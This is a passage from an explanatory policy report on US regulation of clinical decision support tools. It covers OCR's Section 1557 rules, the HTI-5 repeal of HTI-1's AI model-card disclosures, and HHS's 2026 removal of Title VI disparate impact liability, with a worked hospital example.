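OCR sent its letter on AI on 10 January 2025, ten days before the Trump administration took office. The letter added no binding duties but listed practical options for hospitals and insurers. To identify tools, they could keep an internal register of the AI they used, ask vendors about inputs before buying, and prefer vendors that answered. They could also test whether a tool's output varied with a patient's race, sex or other protected characteristic. Changing a patient's recorded race would reveal the kidney multiplier but not any bias in the cost-based tool, which didn't use race as an input.

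To reduce risk, OCR suggested that organizations let staff override and report questionable outputs, audit tools in actual use, and tell patients about tools that posed a risk of discrimination. OCR also said that, besides the factors in the rule, HHS might consider what information was available when an organization used a tool in judging whether its efforts to identify tools were reasonable. This offered some protection to a hospital that used a tool before researchers had exposed a problem with it.

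### Enforcement

Patients can complain to OCR, which can also open compliance reviews. Before it takes enforcement action, OCR must try to secure voluntary compliance, for example by reviewing an organization's policies and advising on changes. If that fails, it can move to end federal funding or refer the case to the Department of Justice. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare and Medicaid money, so the threat of losing it gives OCR considerable leverage.

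OCR had already used these methods on decision tools during the pandemic, when six states revised their crisis standards of care after OCR took up concerns about discrimination. The 2024 rule also required covered entities with 15 or more employees to appoint a Section 1557 coordinator and set up a grievance procedure, so a patient could complain to the hospital first.

Patients can also sue under Section 1557, as courts have long allowed. Commenters wanted OCR to confirm that these suits could include disparate impact claims on every protected ground, which they argued mattered more as automated systems took over decisions about resources. OCR left the question to the courts in its Federal Register reply.

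Both routes are difficult for patients who do not know that a tool influenced their care. Commenters warned that this would limit complaints and asked OCR to look for violations itself. OCR promised to use compliance reviews as well, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public enforcement case or court ruling under 92.210. OCR still enforces Section 1557 in other areas. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that OCR had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions to Duke's medical school.

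### Court challenges to the wider rule

The main lawsuits against the 2024 rule were about gender identity, not decision support tools. Tennessee and 14 other states sued in federal court in Mississippi. On 3 July 2024, two days before the rule took effect, Judge Louis Guirola issued a nationwide injunction against enforcing its gender identity provisions. Healthcare Law Insights' *Section 1557*, a legal note on the order, quotes its list of affected provisions, which includes 92.206 through 92.211. The order applied to these provisions only so far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity, so hospitals' other duties under 92.210 were unaffected.

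On the same day, a federal court in Texas went further and suspended the entire rule, including 92.210, in Texas and Montana. At the end of August 2024, it narrowed its order to provisions on sex discrimination, so the order no longer affected paragraphs (b) and (c) when they began to apply in May 2025.

Judge Guirola ended the Mississippi case on 22 October 2025 by striking down a shorter list of provisions, again only as far as they covered gender identity. The *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025) does not list 92.210, and HHS confirmed in a June 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026) that the unlisted provisions remain in force. The judgment still affects 92.210 indirectly, because it removed gender identity from the rule's definition of sex discrimination. OCR can no longer rely on that part of the definition if a tool disadvantages transgender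 patients.

Litigation over that definition continued in 2026. In its *Plaintiffs Opening Brief* (2026), filed in an appeal in April, McComb Childrens Clinic asks the court to strike down the rule's provision on "sex stereotypes" as well.

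## The repeal of HTI-1's disclosures and the end of disparate impact rules (2025 to December 2026)

HTI-1's source attributes became mandatory on 1 January 2025, and ONC proposed to remove them later that year, which left little time to learn whether they worked.

### Did anyone use the disclosures?

No published study or official count appears to show how many developers filled in the 31 fields properly or how often anyone opened them. This is partly because HTI-1 left the records inside each hospital's software, where outside researchers could not see them, and let developers vouch for their own compliance. HTI-1 also did not require the software to record how users responded to predictive tools.

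HTI-1 also created the Insights condition, a separate duty for developers to report statistics on how customers use certified software. Its measures concern the exchange of health data, not decision support, and ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023) scheduled the first reports for July 2027.

The closest evidence predates the disclosures. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 79% got models from the company that supplied their records software, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

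So HTI-1 covered the most common source of models. Many hospitals had no bias results of their own, and the developer's record might have been their only information. But hospitals without the staff to test a model may also have lacked the staff to read the record's 31 fields. The survey doesn't show whether it was more common for these hospitals to depend on the record or to be unable to read it.

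### The proposal of December 2025

ONC, which HHS renamed ASTP/ONC in 2024, proposed HTI-5 in December 2025. The rule would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The decision support criterion was among the seven. ONC proposed to delete what it called the "AI model card" requirements, meaning the source attributes for predictive tools, together with the duty to manage those tools' risks.

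The proposal was part of a wider deregulation drive. A January 2025 executive order required agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for every new one they issued. ONC also wanted to rebuild certification around FHIR, a standard format that lets different programs request and exchange health data, and to drop many older requirements for specific software features.

ONC gave three main reasons for ending the predictive tool duties: clinicians made little use of the information, the duties cost developers money, and oversight of AI belonged to other bodies. *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, describes ONC's case as based on "a lack of demonstrated clinical utility" and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

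Clinicians probably rarely read the records, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has no time to study how the developer assembled the training data. Opponents replied that ONC had the wrong readers in mind. The people most likely to use the information were the hospital committees that approve AI tools and the staff who buy them, and they might consult a record only once, before a purchase. HTI-1 had let hospitals restrict access to a few administrators. Low use by clinicians is therefore a poor measure of whether the disclosures were useful, and less than a year of experience was a weak basis for deciding that they were not.

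ONC had a better argument on cost, at least for small developers, which had to document and review each tool without a large compliance department. But developers had already built the fields and written their first records by the end of 2024, so repeal could save them only the cost of upkeep and of documenting new tools.

The argument that other bodies should oversee AI depends on whether those bodies actually oversee it. HTI-5 did nothing to close the gaps in the FDA's and OCR's authority. Private accreditation bodies and professional groups can publish standards, but they can't make a vendor disclose how its model performs.

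Opponents included California's attorney general, who objected in February 2026. After the final rule, Nonalgorithmic contrasted the repeal with Medicare's own AI pilot. Records from the pilot emerged the same week and, according to the essay, showed the value of checking on AI developers.

### What HTI-5 changed

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 criteria instead of 34 and revised seven. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had "significantly scaled back its approach" while keeping most of its core objectives. ONC also postponed its proposed changes to the information blocking rules, which restrict companies and providers from obstructing the exchange of health data. It still ended the predictive tool duties on source attributes and intervention risk management.

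In the final rule, ONC argues that lighter requirements will give developers more time to work on what providers need. It also expects lower certification barriers to attract more competitors, which would give providers more choice. That may well happen, but a hospital choosing among more products also needs comparable information about them more, and HTI-1's common format was meant to supply it.

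ONC hopes FHIR will work alongside newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which gives language models a common way to draw on outside data. If it does, hospitals will be able to connect more AI tools to patient records just as the federal requirement to document such tools ends.

ONC kept the decision support criterion in a reduced form. Certified software must still support the kind of help that existed before HTI-1, such as a drug interaction warning or a reminder based on a clinical guideline. The repeal is aimed at the duties HTI-1 added for models trained on data. A developer may still offer a sepsis model and publish a model card for it, but certification will no longer depend on the card.

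*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an expected saving of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which deletes 14 criteria and revises seven. Many of these criteria concern older technology unrelated to AI, so the total doesn't show how much the model cards cost. It counts savings to developers but not the value of the information that hospitals lose.

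The EHR Association (2026), the main trade group for records developers, welcomed the rule. It was "pleased" that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and had dropped or delayed some proposals that worried it. Its statement did not single out the predictive tool duties.

### When the repeal takes effect

The Federal Register published HTI-5 on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect 60 days later. GAO lists the effective date as Monday 28 December, probably because the sixtieth day, 27 December, is a Sunday. GAO issued its review of the rule on 16 November. In such reviews, GAO tells Congress whether an agency followed the required steps for a major rule, but does not judge whether the policy is wise.

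A few of HTI-5's changes do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The decision support change does not seem to be one of them, because ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* tied it to the rule's general effective date.

Until then, developers must still comply with all of HTI-1, including the duty to keep their records and risk summaries up to date. Few are likely to put much work into requirements that end in three weeks.

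ONC has not ordered developers to delete their existing records on 28 December, and some developers may keep them because customers ask. But a record quickly becomes less useful if nobody updates it. When a developer retrains a model on new patients, the old entries on training data and performance no longer describe the product the hospital uses.

### HHS removes disparate impact for race

While ONC was completing HTI-5, OCR narrowed the civil rights rules. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a final rule ending disparate impact liability under its Title VI regulations. HHS published it the next day without a public comment period, and it took effect immediately.

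The HHS rule followed an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact liability from its Title VI regulations that December, and HHS aligned its rule with that change. According to LeadingAge, OCR maintained that it would have acted even without the order.

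HHS deleted three kinds of provision:

- the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect
- the requirement that organizations that had discriminated in the past take affirmative action to overcome the effects
- the permission to give special consideration to race, color or national origin in order to reach groups that a program was not serving adequately

The first had been the basis for challenging neutral-looking algorithms. The other two concerned deliberate efforts to help disadvantaged groups, so removing them also affects what a hospital can safely do to correct a biased tool.

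HHS's main legal argument was that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination and that the department's regulations had gone further than the statute. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the statute itself reaches only intentional discrimination, but it assumed, without deciding, that agencies could ban discriminatory effects by regulation. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1983), a majority of the justices had accepted that agencies could do so. Precedent therefore supported HHS's reading of the statute but did not require it to repeal the regulations.

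HHS also argued that liability for unequal effects raises constitutional problems, confuses organizations and pushes them toward basing decisions on race. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

How far that concern applies to clinical algorithms depends on the remedy. The fix tested for the care management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied changed what the tool predicted, without sorting patients by race. If a hospital instead set a lower cutoff for Black patients, it would treat patients differently by race, and HHS's objection would apply directly.

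Critics say that ending disparate impact rules removes the most practical way to challenge unintended harms. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) made this argument against the Justice Department's rule, noting that effects-based protections had existed for more than 60 years and had let communities contest reduced access to care or harmful delays without proving intent. It also objected to the lack of public comment. HHS's own rule drew similar criticism, including in the opinion piece from the Milbank Memorial Fund.

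HHS says that OCR will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates possible intentional discrimination. Data on an algorithm's effects can therefore still matter, but intent is much harder to prove than disparate impact. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker must have acted "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Courts apply the same idea of intent under Title VI. A hospital that knows its tool favors white patients but keeps it to save money would probably be acting "in spite of" the harm.

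### What remains of the Section 1557 rule

HHS did not amend 92.210, the section on patient care decision support tools. LeadingAge notes that the July changes apply only to the Title VI regulations, so all three paragraphs of 92.210 still bind hospitals and insurers.

But the meaning of "discriminating" has changed for race, color and national origin. The Section 1557 rule requires recipients of federal money to follow the specific prohibitions in HHS's regulations under the four parent statutes. When HHS deleted the effects provision from its Title VI regulations, it therefore removed the clearest regulatory basis for a racial disparate impact claim under Section 1557, without changing the Section 1557 rule itself. A patient could still argue in court that the Affordable Care Act bans unequal effects on its own, but courts were already divided on such claims, and the patient would now have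 to argue without the support of HHS's regulation.

OCR can still challenge the explicit use of race, as in the old kidney equations. It now has little ability to challenge the cost-based care management tool unless an investigator finds evidence of intentional discrimination.

Some separate protections against national origin discrimination survive. The 2024 rule still requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care. For example, if a hospital uses machine translation for critical documents, a qualified human translator must review the result.

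The July rule left the other protected characteristics alone, but they never had identical protection:

| Ground | Can unequal effects break HHS's rules without proof of intent? |
|---|---|
| Race, color, national origin | No longer, since July 2026 |
| Disability | Yes, in some cases, under the Section 504 regulations |
| Age | Yes, in some cases, though reasonable factors other than age can justify a practice |
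| Sex | Uncertain, because the Title IX regulations have no general effects ban like the one HHS deleted |

A triage tool that gives disabled patients low scores could therefore still violate the rules through its effects. HHS has since narrowed disability protection in another respect, with a final rule that weakens protection for people with gender dysphoria. The National Women's Law Center criticized the rule in early November in *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026).

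More changes may follow, since the executive order on disparate impact was not limited to race. It is unclear whether HHS is preparing a new Section 1557 rule. HHS gave notice in June 2026 that the rest of the current rule remains in force, but that was seven weeks before the Title VI change. Earlier changes of president brought new versions of the rule, so 92.210 could easily change too.

### One hospital buying one tool

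Suppose a hospital's records vendor offers a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Nurses will call those with the highest scores. The model uses age, sex and number of past admissions, but not race. Patients who have had trouble getting care tend to have fewer past admissions, so in this example the model gives Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

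In June 2025, both rules applied in full. The hospital's purchasing committee could see in the source attributes what inputs the model used, who was in the training data and how the vendor had measured fairness. The committee might have noticed that the vendor had tested the model only at urban teaching hospitals. The source attributes could still have failed to show the racial gap, since HTI-1 let the vendor choose how to measure fairness, but the committee would have known what to ask about.

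By January 2027, the position will be different:

| Stage | June 2025 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | The vendor must supply the source attributes | The vendor decides what to disclose |
| Listing the tool under 92.210 | Required because the tool uses age and sex; the inputs are in the record | Still required, but the hospital may have to ask the vendor for the inputs |
| Managing risk | The vendor and the hospital both have duties | Only the hospital has a federal duty under these two rules |
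| Complaint that Black patients get fewer calls | OCR can require the hospital to justify the disparity or adopt a fairer alternative | OCR needs evidence of intentional discrimination |
| Complaint that disabled patients get fewer calls | OCR can examine the unequal effects | OCR can still examine the unequal effects |

The two changes reinforce each other. A hospital that receives less information from the vendor can more easily claim that it didn't know about a problem. If the hospital does discover the racial gap, it has less legal reason to fix the gap under the July rule.

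The hospital can still choose to protect its patients by testing the model on its own records, comparing missed readmissions by race and asking the vendor to replace past admissions with a better measure of illness. It can also write HTI-1's 31 items into the purchase contract and refuse to buy without them. A large hospital system has the money and bargaining power to insist on this. A small rural hospital, whose patients may look least like those in the training data, will often have to accept whatever the vendor offers.
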